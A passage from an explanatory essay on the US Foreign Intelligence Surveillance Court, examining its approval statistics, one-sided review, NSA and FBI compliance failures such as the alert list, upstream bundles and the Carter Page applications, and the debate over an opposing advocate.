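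The panel ruled for the government in November. It pointed out that spying and terrorism are crimes, and that the act's definition of an American foreign agent is closely tied to criminal conduct. Evidence for prosecuting a spy is therefore also foreign intelligence, and prosecution may be the best way to stop him. The panel concluded that neither the act nor the Constitution required the restrictions. Under the test it adopted, the government need only have a "realistic option" of dealing with the agent other than by prosecution. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still gives this test as the law.

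The government won partly by arguing that the 1978 act had never limited the use of this surveillance for prosecutions, an argument it had never made to the FISC or, apparently, to any other court or to Congress. The panel allowed the new argument because the proceedings were ex parte. Kris, who later urged Collyer to read the law narrowly, was then a Justice Department official and helped write the government's briefs. One of the three judges, Laurence Silberman, had disputed the department's defense of the planned court in 1978. The American Civil Liberties Union and an association of defense lawyers filed briefs on the other side, but the government was the only party, so nobody had a right to appeal its win.

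The judges' unanimous stand is very strong evidence of their independence, and they saw the danger to defendants without an opposing lawyer to point it out. But the FISC and the government agreed that the FBI should watch this target, and disagreed only about which officials could direct the investigation. The judges may also have been wrong about the law. The Court of Review complained that Lamberth's opinion didn't clearly explain its basis.

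### Checking that leaves little trace

The 2002 dispute became public because the judges published their opinion. The Congressional Research Service some years later called it the only one the court had published since 1978. Published opinions have become more common since Snowden, but they are mostly about Section 702 and new legal questions. For an ordinary wiretap, Boasberg explained, the government submits its material and "I'm just signing off." He doesn't write an opinion on why there was probable cause, so there is little to publish. The legal adviser's analysis stays secret, and many of the exchanges that the court's defenders rely on are phone calls.

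The statistics don't show what kind of changes the court obtains. Walton warned that he was trying to measure "informal communications between the branches", and that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial or whether the court alone had caused it. The law professor Stephen Vladeck called the data "practically useless" unless people knew what kind of pushback lay behind it, CIO reported. Walton's count rises by one whether a judge cuts a wiretap from 90 days to 30 or a Justice Department lawyer adds a relevant paragraph at the court's request. The court's present figures can also undercount its work, because they leave out requests that a judge granted unmodified after the government supplied important extra facts, something the court says happens regularly.

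The same letters can also support a less flattering account. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that the court's staff met government lawyers as often as two or three times a week, and suggested that critics could see the two as working closely together. Until 2009 the court's offices were in the Justice Department's headquarters. Strict review would require frequent contact with the government, but so would helping it write applications that a judge could sign. An adviser who tells the FBI about a gap in its evidence against the engineer protects him if the FBI can't fill the gap. But if the FBI fills it, or merely rewords the application to avoid it, the adviser has helped to get him wiretapped.

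According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the procedure also did not stop the FBI from using seriously flawed applications to obtain orders against Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and keeping him under surveillance for 11 months. That case became known because of an unusual later investigation. Boasberg's question about the wife's computer is a good one, but nobody outside the system can find out how often judges ask it, or whether the FBI has ever dropped a wiretap because it had no answer.

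## What an approval rate can and cannot show

Phone calls between the court's staff and the Justice Department leave little to count, so the public argument has mostly been about refusals. Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies sent the FISC 33,900 requests and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97 percent. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2014) gives these figures and argues that people should stop treating them as evidence that the court neglects its job. Like the court's defenders, Clarke reasons that agencies that fear the court send it few requests worth refusing. But then the rate isn't evidence that the court does its job well, either. The argument also leaves open whether judges who hear only one side are good at catching bad requests.

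### One year, two official counts

The Department of Justice, which counts only final applications, reported 254 requests for wiretaps and physical searches in 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which also counts drafts that the government abandoned because the judge objected, reported 257. Judges denied three requests outright, but by the Administrative Office's count they approved only 157 unchanged.

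| Year and counter | Requests | Approved unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, courts' office | 308 | 228 (74%) | 64 (21%) | 15 (5%) | 0 |
| 2025, courts' office | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 (6%) | 3 (1%) |
| 2025, Justice Department | 250 | 242 (97%) | 8 (3%) | – | 0 |

(The department's row leaves out four applications for physical searches alone, because the department didn't state their outcome. One of the 308 requests from 2024 was still pending at the end of the year.)

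The approval rate for 2025 was 100 percent if one counts final applications, 99 percent if one counts everything the judges didn't refuse outright, and 61 percent if one counts only what they approved as proposed. The difference is even clearer for the three business records requests the government made that year. The judges modified none of them by the department's count and all three by the courts' count.

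Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, noted that in 2013 the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, of which the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2 percent. Lin compared this with Walton's figure of about 24 percent changed during part of that year. Lin thought critics could fairly reply that the other 76 percent went through unchanged, but that 76 percent is "a far cry from 99+ percent."

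"Modified" covers nearly as wide a range of changes here as it did in Walton's count. The Administrative Office counts only substantive changes to the proposed order, but its examples include a new reporting requirement, a different description of the target or account, a shorter period of surveillance, and altered minimization rules. Partial denials are more informative, because in those cases the judge approved some targets, accounts, places or methods of collection and rejected others.

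The counts also give every order the same weight. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts each renewal as a separate order, so if the FBI watched the shipyard engineer for a year, the judge's approvals would add about four to the total. If the FBI found a second email account and the judge added it to an existing order, the total wouldn't change. The court ruled on three Section 702 certifications in 2024 and modified all of them. They account for only three entries in the courts' figures, but the program had nearly 300,000 targets that year and 349,823 in 2025. If the judges got every certification wrong, the approval rate for the whole court would barely change.

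Even a famous refusal can be hard to find in the totals. The court listed its decision on the request left pending from 2024 separately from the 257 and did not count it in either year's outcomes. That request may well have been the one a judge refused in January 2025, which concerned the FBI's secret surveillance technique.

### Two reviewers with almost the same refusal rate

Better counting would not solve the larger problem, that the agencies decide which requests to send. Suppose there are two reviewers who never refuse a sound request. The strict one catches 90 percent of defective requests, and the agencies know this and take care, so only 1 request in 1,000 is defective. The lax one catches 1 percent, and the agencies learn that almost anything gets through, so 1 request in 10 is defective. Both reviewers approve about 99.9 percent of requests.

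| Out of 100,000 requests | Strict reviewer | Lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective requests sent | 100 | 10,000 |
| Refusals | 90 (0.09%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Defective requests approved | 10 (0.01%) | 9,900 (9.9%) |

The lax reviewer refuses slightly more often and approves 990 times as many defective requests. In general, if a share *d* of requests is defective and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, the refusal rate is *d* × *c* and the rate of wrongful approvals is *d* × (1 − *c*). The published figures give only the product *d* × *c*, so calculating how many defective requests were approved requires learning *d* or *c* some other way.

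The FISC refused eleven requests in 34 years, an approval rate of 99.97 percent. That rate does not show how many requests the judges wrongly approved. If all eleven refusals were correct and the judges caught 90 percent of defective requests, they wrongly approved about one. If they caught 1 percent, they wrongly approved about 1,100.

The example uses numbers chosen to make the refusal rates match. Agencies facing a lax reviewer might instead send 1 defective request in 5, and then the lax reviewer would refuse about twice as often as the strict one. Or they might be careful for other reasons and send hardly any defective requests. So different refusal rates are no better a guide to two reviewers' strictness than similar ones.

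Clarke explains why agencies would adjust in this way. In an ordinary lawsuit, both sides have a reason to settle if they can predict the result. An agency that wants a wiretap has nobody to settle with, so it either asks the judge or goes without. Since asking takes time and losing damages goodwill, an agency that can predict the judge's answer will send only requests it expects to win. After tens of thousands of requests, the government can predict the FISC's answers very well, and in doubtful cases it can learn the answer from the judge's reaction to the draft.

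Clarke thinks the rate is so close to 100 percent because of this reaction. Without it, government lawyers would presumably still file requests with, say, an 80 percent chance of success, and would lose some of them. For the same reason, Clarke predicts that adding an opposing lawyer in the most significant cases wouldn't change the rate much. Such a reform could therefore work very well without changing the approval rate that prompted it.

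The share of requests that the judges changed or refused, in whole or in part, rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 39 percent in 2025. This rise could have the same two explanations, that the judges became stricter or that the government's drafts became worse. In April 2024 Congress required the court to appoint lawyers to review wiretap applications. It also required the government to include information that might clear the target and to certify that its applications were accurate and complete. Those rules could have made the review stricter, but they also added requirements that the government's applications could fail to meet.

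### Other judges who hear one side

If Clarke's theory is correct, one-sided requests should nearly always succeed in other courts too. The closest comparison is with wiretaps in criminal investigations. Between 1968 and 2012, state and federal agencies asked for 50,419 of these, and judges approved 99.93 percent. Clarke also looked at "sneak and peek" warrants, which let investigators search a place and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2008, judges approved 760 of 763 requests for these warrants and 527 of 528 requests to extend the delay.

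Outside law enforcement the rates were lower. Connecticut judges granted 90 percent of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between 2009 and 2013. The US patent office granted 92 percent of the 12,874 patent re-examination requests it had received since 1981. Clarke warns against relying on these comparisons, because both procedures can lead to a hearing with the other side present. The restraining order rate does fit the theory in a way Clarke doesn't discuss, because someone who needs protection from a violent partner usually hasn't applied before and can't know what the judge will accept, so more of these requests should fail.

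Clarke uses the comparison against two popular explanations of the FISC's record. James Carr, a former FISC judge, had attributed the approval rate to the low standard of proof the government must meet. But criminal wiretaps and delayed-notice warrants have different requirements, and judges approve those almost as often. Others blamed the court's mostly Republican appointees, and Clarke replies that the wider federal judiciary is more politically mixed and approves applications at similarly high rates. Party therefore isn't needed to explain the rate, but it could still affect the rulings, because on Clarke's own theory a deferential judge and a demanding one could have identical approval rates.

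Comparing the FISC's denial rate with that of ordinary courts is unfair to ordinary judges, because the FISC's figure includes drafts that the government abandoned. *Confirmed*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, compared the two for 2016. The FISC denied 8 of 1,485 applications in full, about 0.5 percent, while state and federal judges denied 2 of 3,170 applications for criminal wiretaps, or 0.06 percent. An anonymous commenter under the post, who claimed to have made at least 139 applications for warrants and wiretaps as a prosecutor, recalled one judge who wouldn't sign but suggested trying a colleague. The commenter doubted that officials had ever recorded such encounters as refusals.

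The official figures on criminal wiretaps have other gaps. For 2024, judges reported authorizing 558 wiretaps for which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts received no matching report from prosecutors. Extensions also matter because they can make a wiretap much longer. In one California drug case, ten extensions turned a 30-day order into a 330-day wiretap. The office counted 1,242 extensions in its *Wiretap Report* for 2025, 22 percent fewer than the year before.

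There are no national figures for most other warrants. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, wrote to emptywheel to object that magistrate judges don't handle wiretaps and that nobody keeps statistics on how often they grant, deny or modify the warrants they do handle.

### Three minutes in Utah

Utah is an exception, because its police apply for search warrants through an electronic system that records the time of each step to the second. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used these records to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. An officer fills in a template, and the system alerts the judge on duty. It times the review from when the judge opens the file until the judge approves or denies the application, or the officer withdraws it.

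Utah's approval rate also depends on how applications are counted. The judges approved 89.9 percent on first submission. Excluding applications that the officers withdrew, the rate is 93 percent, and after resubmissions it reaches 98 percent.

The review times are much harder to explain away. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. The median was 2:50 for approvals, including the time to prepare the warrant, and 6:54 for denials. Judges finished a tenth of the approvals in 57 seconds or less. The researchers compared these times with the length of the applications and concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the applications they approved. One judge approved a night-time no-knock raid in 46 seconds, though the application contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument.

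Utah's judiciary disputes this. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that it had pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. By its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing a mean with a median. A few very long reviews can raise the mean without affecting the median, so a 12-minute mean is compatible with half of all reviews taking three minutes or less. The researchers' own mean fell from nearly 23 minutes to nine when they removed 17 extreme cases.

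De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 approved files chosen at random. They thought most deserved approval, but found several with very weak grounds, such as a warrant for DNA samples from two people in a car because one of them had been sitting above a stolen gun. In a separate sample of 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, one that took 39 seconds allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a broken screen protector and didn't identify its owner. The researchers stress that they don't know what share of all applications judges should have rejected, so they can't calculate how often the judges were wrong.

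Utah's judges were not pure rubber stamps. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved less than 80 percent, and officers described waiting to submit an application until a judge they preferred was on duty. The researchers believe the system probably stops the worst requests but misses subtler faults.

Utah's judges refused about 6 percent of applications on first submission, in reviews that took about three minutes. The FISC refused 1 percent of its requests outright in 2025, after a much slower review. The difference probably has more to do with who applies than with how strict the review is. The Utah officers averaged about ten applications each over nearly three years, often without a lawyer checking them first, whereas specialist lawyers prepare every request to the FISC.

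The comparison with other courts therefore supports two opposite conclusions. The FISC may be a normal court whose approval rate looks strange only to people unfamiliar with the rate for ordinary warrants. Or judges may be poor at reviewing applications whenever they hear only one side, in which case the FISC is typical but still a weak check. Clarke accepts that the objection is credible and says it moves the debate from the failings of one court to the general drawbacks of deciding in secret.

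The Utah findings make the pessimistic conclusion more plausible for ordinary search warrants. They are weaker evidence about the FISC, where more people check each request. But the FISC needs to be more careful than an ordinary court, because its mistakes are so rarely challenged later at trial.

### Measures that would separate a strict reviewer from a lax one

The most direct way to measure what share of defective requests a judge catches is to mix fictitious applications with known faults, such as an informant with no stated record of reliability, in with the real ones. Out of twenty fakes, the strict reviewer in the example would catch about eighteen and the lax one would probably miss them all. The presiding judge would have to agree to the test, since government lawyers may not lie to a court on their own initiative, and somebody would have to stop any approved fake before it reached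 a phone company. The judges would know that any application might be a test, which might inflate the results but would give them a reason to read every file carefully.

Comparing draft applications with final orders would measure how much surveillance the court prevents. Suppose the FBI asked to watch the engineer's phone, email and home for 90 days, and the judge allowed only the phone and email for 45. A researcher with security clearance could add up the accounts, places and days that judges removed, and count separately the cases where the government only added a paragraph to its application. The FISC's figures on partial denials are a crude start. Nobody could do this in Utah, because state agencies told the researchers that they don't keep refused applications for long, if at all. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that everyone missed.

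Comparing judges would also help. If similar requests reach different judges more or less by chance, and one judge cuts back half of them while another cuts back a tenth, at least one judge is applying the law badly. The FISC suits this test better than Utah does, because it already guards against judge shopping. There were only about 23 requests per judge in 2025, so a researcher would have to combine several years of data, and exclude renewals, which normally go back to the same judge. Even then, the comparison would not reveal a kind of fault that all eleven judges missed.

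An audit of approved files avoids that problem because it checks for mistakes directly. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that courts pick past decisions at random for a group to review, with defense lawyers taking part. The sample needn't be large. If an auditor who could recognize every defect drew 50 approved files from each of the two imaginary reviewers, the chance of finding at least one bad approval would be 99.5 percent for the lax reviewer and 0.5 percent for the strict one. But an auditor who reads only the application has the same information as the judge. If an FBI agent left out the fact that would have cleared the engineer, the auditor can find it only in the FBI's own case file.

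## What a court learns when only the government speaks

A fact the FBI leaves out of its application can't affect the ruling, however carefully the judge reads. Economists have studied when someone who relies on an interested party for information can still learn the truth, and their findings are more hopeful than one might expect.

### When one side is enough

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker may not need competition between interested parties, which is commonly believed to bring out all the relevant facts. One party can be enough if the decision maker knows which facts matter, knows what the party wants, and thinks hard about why the party might keep quiet. The decision maker must also be able to check whatever the party presents, so that the party can leave things out but can't get away with a lie.

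Suppose the evidence against the shipyard engineer has a strength from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely, and the FBI agent holds a document that proves the score. The agent wants the judge to think the evidence is strong, and can either disclose the document or withhold it. A naive judge would assume that a silent agent has average evidence, 5.5, so agents with a 6 or better would disclose. A judge who anticipates this knows that a silent agent has between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so agents with a 4 or 5 now do better by disclosing. That leaves scores of 1 to 3, which average 2, so the agent with a 3 discloses too, and then the agent with a 2. Only an agent with a 1 gains nothing by disclosing, so the judge can infer that a silent agent has the weakest possible evidence. Economists call this unraveling.

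The unraveling stops early if silence can have an innocent explanation. Jiang (2025) makes this point about company managers in a set of lecture slides, *Disclosure models*. If investors give silent managers the benefit of the doubt, managers with bad enough news can withhold it. In the engineer's case, suppose that half of all agents have no such document and can't prove that they don't. Out of 100 agents, the silent ones will be the 50 without a document, whose cases average 5.5, and the 20 who have a document but score only 1 to 4, whose cases average 2.5. The judge's best estimate for a silent agent is then about 4.6. Agents with a 5 or better still speak, but even though the judge reasons correctly, an agent with a worthless case can hide among those who had nothing to show.

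Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, examined an earlier step, fact-finding. They argued that two advocates may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator if people's rewards depend on the final decision. In a hypothetical case, an investigator gets credit only when the evidence tips the decision one way or the other, and a search on either side succeeds 40 percent of the time. Searching one side earns credit 40 percent of the time, and searching both raises that to only 48 percent, because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The extra 8 percentage points may not be worth the effort of a second search. An advocate who wants one outcome has a better reason to search, because searching raises the chance of winning from zero to 24 percent even when the opponent searches too.

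A judge in a secret court often can't check the government's evidence, since an application may summarize what an informant heard from somebody else or describe NSA software that the judge has never seen. The judge also doesn't know which documents exist, and so can't tell whether an agent has left out an email that would help clear the target. The FBI has to look for facts on both sides, but only the facts against the target will get it the wiretap. The duty of candor is supposed to make up for these problems by requiring the government to disclose what an opposing lawyer would have found.

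Unraveling also depends on the interested party knowing its own facts. In the court's first big compliance crisis, the NSA didn't.

### The alert list

The NSA held nearly everyone's phone records but could search them only with numbers it had specific grounds to link to terrorism. In August 2006, three months after the FISC approved the program, the agency described an automatic "alert list" that compared each day's incoming records with numbers of interest. It reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met that standard. At a hearing, Judge Malcolm Howard asked an NSA witness to affirm that the report was accurate.

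The description was false. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), by Judge Reggie Walton, reports that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or 11 percent, had been approved as of January 2009. The NSA had run unapproved numbers against the records every day since May 2006 and had repeated a similar description in each later report. The government disclosed the problem to the court on January 15, 2009.

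The NSA said that some of its staff thought the rule covered only "archived" data. Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive the data and so could have ignored the rule whenever it liked. The agency's explanation for the false description is easier to believe. One of its lawyers had sent colleagues a draft in 2006 and asked them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected it, and no single person at the agency fully understood how the system worked.

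Other breaches came out around the same time. Thirty-one analysts unknowingly searched the records in April 2008, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the test. The NSA retrained them and changed the software, but two analysts used another 280 unchecked numbers that winter. In February 2009 the agency discovered a second automatic tool that had been breaking the rule since 2006.

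The U.S. government (2009) admitted that its descriptions were inaccurate but asked the court to leave the order alone because repairs were under way. Walton refused. On March 2 he let the NSA keep collecting records, because the government insisted that the program was vital, but barred analysts from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each search or someone's life was in imminent danger. He was skeptical that the program was vital, since after nearly three years the government could point to only three new preliminary investigations. Walton wrote that the court had to "rely heavily on the government to monitor this program" and no longer had the confidence to do so. On April 30, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the NSA told the Justice Department that it had found more breaches.

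### Messages that came in bundles

Later that year the NSA finished a review of its other bulk program, which collected Internet metadata. The agency had repeatedly assured the court that it took only what the judges had authorized, but virtually every record collected since 2004 included something they hadn't authorized.

The next revelation concerned Section 702. Besides getting messages from email companies, the NSA intercepted Internet traffic in transit, which it called upstream collection. From 2008 the judges believed this would pick up individual messages to or from a target, or in some cases messages that mentioned the target's address. They also believed the NSA would collect messages between people inside the United States only in "theoretically possible" cases. On May 2, 2011, the government told the court in a letter titled "Clarification" that the NSA was collecting whole "transactions",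 some of which bundled many messages. If one message in a bundle mentioned the Dubai broker's address, the NSA got the rest of the bundle too, even if an American had written all of it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011, by Judge John Bates, describes how the court sent written questions and follow-ups, and warned officials in July that it might be unable to approve the collection. The NSA then examined by hand a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million it had collected in six months. It estimated that it was collecting 2,000 to 10,000 bundles a year that contained at least one wholly domestic message.

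That estimate left out transactions with only one message, which the NSA hadn't checked. After the court raised the omission, Bates worked out a rough upper figure. The NSA had found domestic messages in 10 of the 5,081 bundles in its sample, or 0.197 percent, and had said the rate for single messages should be no higher. Bates applied that rate to about 11.9 million single messages and got about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year.

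The NSA also couldn't classify 224 bundles in the sample, and it asked Bates to presume that none contained a domestic message. He accepted that the number was probably small but would not presume that it was zero. This comes close to the skepticism in Milgrom and Roberts's argument. Bates could decline to give the government the full benefit of the doubt once he knew exactly what information was missing, but before May 2011 he had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

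Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. On October 3 he ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Collection had continued in the meantime, as the law allowed. In November the court approved new rules that isolated the riskiest bundles, cut the time the NSA could keep upstream Internet messages to two years and banned analysts from searching them for Americans.

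### "Lack of candor"

NSA analysts broke the ban on searching for Americans, and the judges again learned the extent of it late. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), by Judge Rosemary Collyer, describes a study by the NSA's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, of searches from the first three months of 2015. The study found far more forbidden searches than the government had disclosed. The NSA's compliance office was also investigating. The government mentioned neither investigation at Collyer's October 4, 2016, hearing on the yearly renewal of Section 702. It told the court on October 24, two days before her deadline for ruling.

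Collyer blamed an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". emptywheel's *NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's Lack of Candor Accusations* (2017) quotes the explanation that Paul Morris, an NSA lawyer, later gave for a ten-month delay. He believed the agency had first reported some errors in 2015, and said its investigators were still trying to establish the scale of the problem. This explains why the NSA couldn't give the judge a full account in early October, but not why nobody mentioned the investigation.

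Collyer put off her ruling for six months, while the previous year's approvals stayed in force. The government asked for time until late May 2017, but she gave it until late April. In January the NSA still couldn't say which of its systems analysts had used for the forbidden searches. In March the government gave up collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice that had produced the most troublesome bundles, and promised to destroy the upstream Internet messages in its main databases. Collyer then approved the program.

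Her opinion describes several other long-running failures. The NSA estimated that 85 percent of one group of searches for Americans, made with a particular tool over six months, broke the rules. Problems with that tool went back to about 2012. No analyst had ever received the training required to work with the bundles that the NSA had to isolate after 2011. The FBI had also let private contractors see raw intercepted messages under a written agreement between agencies. Collyer thought this looked like a deliberate decision. The court did not learn of it until 2016, after Justice Department reviewers came across it.

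### Carter Page

The NSA's failures were in how it ran large programs, which judges can observe only indirectly. When the government asks to wiretap a named person, the judge examines the evidence itself, so false or missing facts might seem easier to catch.

Carter Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. In August 2016, FBI lawyers thought it was a "close call" whether they had enough evidence to wiretap him as a Russian agent. The following month, investigators received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom Trump's opponents were paying for research. Officials said the reports pushed the application "over the line". The FISC approved the wiretap that October and renewed it three times.

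In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, Horowitz (2019), the Justice Department's Inspector General, told senators that his investigation had found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. For example, none of the applications mentioned that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told the agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. Some of those dealings overlapped with the facts the FBI was using against him. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose answers raised serious doubts about Steele's reports. The investigators didn't tell the Justice Department's lawyers, so all three renewals left the doubts out.

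The Washington Times (2019) reported that Horowitz also found an FBI lawyer had doctored evidence before the wiretap's renewal in 2017. The lawyer changed an email about Page's relationship with the other agency to say that Page was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had misled the court on purpose, though he found their explanations unsatisfactory. He didn't speculate about whether accurate applications would have failed. His report came three years after the first order. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had publicly accused the FBI of misleading the court almost two years before the report, but establishing what had happened took a million documents and more than 170 interviews, which was more than any judge could have done in a week on duty.

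Soon after the report came out, Collyer publicly ordered the government to explain to the court how it would prevent a repetition. The Justice Department conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two of the four orders. In March 2020, Judge Boasberg barred officials who were under disciplinary review over their surveillance applications from working on new ones.

### Twenty-nine other files

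Page's case was politically charged, so it might have been unusual. Horowitz's office therefore checked 29 other applications for surveillance of Americans against the FBI's supporting files. It reported in March 2020 that the FBI couldn't produce four of the files. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. The Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications and eventually told the court of 209 errors. It considered four material and said none undermined the finding of probable cause.

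The department's figures are reassuring about the kind of mistake this audit could detect. Most of the errors seem to have been small, and an agent who loses the document behind a true statement has not misled anybody. But comparing an application with its supporting file reveals what the agent got wrong or couldn't back up, not what the agent left out, and the worst failures in Page's case were omissions. The department also decided for itself which errors were material. The audit is good evidence that the FBI was careless with its paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how often judges lacked a fact that would have helped the target.

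### Searches for donors, protesters and a senator

FBI agents could search Section 702 messages for Americans only if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. An FISC opinion from April 2022, which the government released in May 2023, disclosed widespread violations of this limit. The 278,000 improper searches reported in Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers 278,000 times in 2021* included a single batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Batches like that one probably account for a good part of the total, so agents made fewer than 278,000 separate decisions to search. Agents had also searched for racial justice protesters and activist groups, according to *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.

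The court found a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries" and still approved the FBI's revised rules. In the year to November 2022, the FBI ran about 204,000 searches for Americans, down 94 percent from nearly 3.4 million the year before. Officials attributed the drop to new systems and training. The court acknowledged progress in April 2023. However, EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) lists further improper searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. The Justice Department's reviewers could examine only some of the FBI's searches, and disputes over the FBI's tools for filtering messages began in 2024.

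### Who found the breaches

| Breach | Who found it | Time before the court knew |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved numbers on the alert list | The government | 2 years 8 months |
| Unauthorized Internet metadata | The NSA | About 5 years |
| Bundled upstream messages | The government | About 2 years 8 months |
| Banned searches of upstream messages | The NSA's Inspector General and compliance office | At least 18 months |
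| Errors in the Page applications | The Justice Department's Inspector General | Up to 3 years |
| Errors in 29 other applications | The Justice Department's Inspector General | Varied |
| Improper FBI searches | Justice Department reviewers | Varied |

Judges found none of the seven. Staff at the agencies or the Justice Department found four, inspectors general found two, and the NSA's Inspector General and compliance staff both helped find the remaining one. Outsiders found none, although members of Congress raised concerns about the Page case.

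The list is a biased sample. It consists of failures large enough to become public and leaves out any false statement that a legal adviser caught in a draft. The judges also did useful work after a disclosure, as when Bates's questions produced an estimate of how many domestic messages the NSA was collecting. But the list also understates the failures, because it can't include a breach that no insider noticed or reported. *FISA Violations*, a critical summary of the court's compliance record, points out that the court has no independent means of verifying that agencies obey it. Judges in Canada and Britain, who also rely on their security services for the facts, have found similar failures of candor.

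### Is self-reporting the check working?

Defenders can read the same list as a success. Officials told the court about embarrassing breaches that no judge would have found, knowing that their agencies could lose powers as a result. The NSA lost its free access to phone records in 2009, had part of its Section 702 collection ruled unconstitutional in 2011, and gave up a type of collection in 2017. On this view, a court doesn't need its own inspectors if agencies fear it enough to inspect themselves. Collyer largely agreed. Her 2017 opinion for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the program mainly because she thought oversight by the agencies themselves, the Justice Department and ODNI generally found and fixed problems in good time.

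The long delays in the table don't refute this by themselves, because each includes both the time it took somebody to notice the breach and the time it took to tell the judge. Officials can't report breaches they don't know about, but fear of the court can make them look for breaches, and it may have done so in 2009. The NSA's director ordered a full technical review on the day the government reported the alert list, and Walton then required a sworn account of the results. The second forbidden tool turned up during that review.

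A fairer test is how quickly the government reports a breach after noticing it, and the defenders' case is weaker on that test. Collyer wrote that the government failed "too often" to report breaches promptly. She cited a five-month delay that it blamed on an office reorganization and an eleven-month delay that it blamed partly on work to fix the problem, although officials are supposed to send a preliminary notice while that work is going on. The NSA's failure to mention its analysts' violations at the hearing of October 4, 2016, was worse, because the judge was about to decide on the rules they were breaking.

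An official who knows of a breach gains by reporting it only if the penalty for reporting is smaller than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Judges rarely discover breaches themselves, so that chance depends almost entirely on other people inside the government. Very harsh penalties for reported breaches give officials a reason to keep quiet, but lenient ones give them little reason to obey. Punishing late disclosure more severely than the breach itself would avoid some of this difficulty, and Collyer's anger over the missed disclosure was a step in that direction. But in all three of the big NSA cases, the court let most of the collection continue while the agency fixed the problems, so the penalty for late disclosure was modest.

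Self-reporting worked best where the people who found the breach had no stake in the surveillance. Compliance staff and inspectors general lose little when a judge restricts a program, and may gain by exposing a fault. In Page's case, the investigators who knew about the doubts also wanted the wiretap, and they did not pass the doubts on before Horowitz's team began its review.

Horowitz recommended changing the FBI's request form so that agents must identify any information that tends to disprove the case against the target. This addresses the weak point in the theory, because an agent who left out a known fact would be giving a false answer on a form that an inspector can later check. The change does less about facts that the agent never looked for or didn't recognize as helpful to the target. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument suggests relying on someone who gains from finding such facts,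 and the new form doesn't give anyone that incentive.

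## Whether a lawyer arguing the other side changes the outcome

After Snowden's disclosures, several people who knew the FISC well urged Congress to give it an opposing lawyer, who would have a reason to look for what the government had left out. In 2015 Congress chose something weaker, a list of security-cleared outsiders whom the judges can ask for help.

### The reformers and Judge Bates

*Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, a 2021 law journal note by Chin, quotes two former FISC judges who saw a need for opposing argument. James Robertson told a federal privacy board in July 2013 that "judging is choosing between adversaries". James Carr recalled "several occasions" between 2002 and 2008 when the government raised a new legal question and the court would have benefited from hearing someone challenge it. He wanted Congress to let the judges appoint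 an independent lawyer in such cases.

Proposals differed on who the opposing lawyer should be. The law professor Orin Kerr suggested using the Justice Department's own oversight lawyers, according to Patel and Koreh's *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*. Stephen Vladeck replied that government lawyers would find it hard to attack the government's position zealously in a pending case. He proposed having private lawyers argue against the government as special advocates. The first House version of the USA FREEDOM Act, from October 2013, would have created a permanent office for such an advocate, who could read every application and every past ruling, ask to join any case, and appeal.

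John Bates, the judge who had ruled against the NSA in 2011, wrote to Congress in January 2014 to oppose these plans. By then he ran the federal courts' administrative office. He warned that an advocate would slow the court down, and that the government would tell the judges less if it also had to tell an independent opponent. He added that the advocate couldn't talk to the person under surveillance or investigate the facts, so the hearing still wouldn't be a real contest. Bates claimed to speak for his fellow FISC judges. The chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the West, wrote to Congress to say he disapproved.

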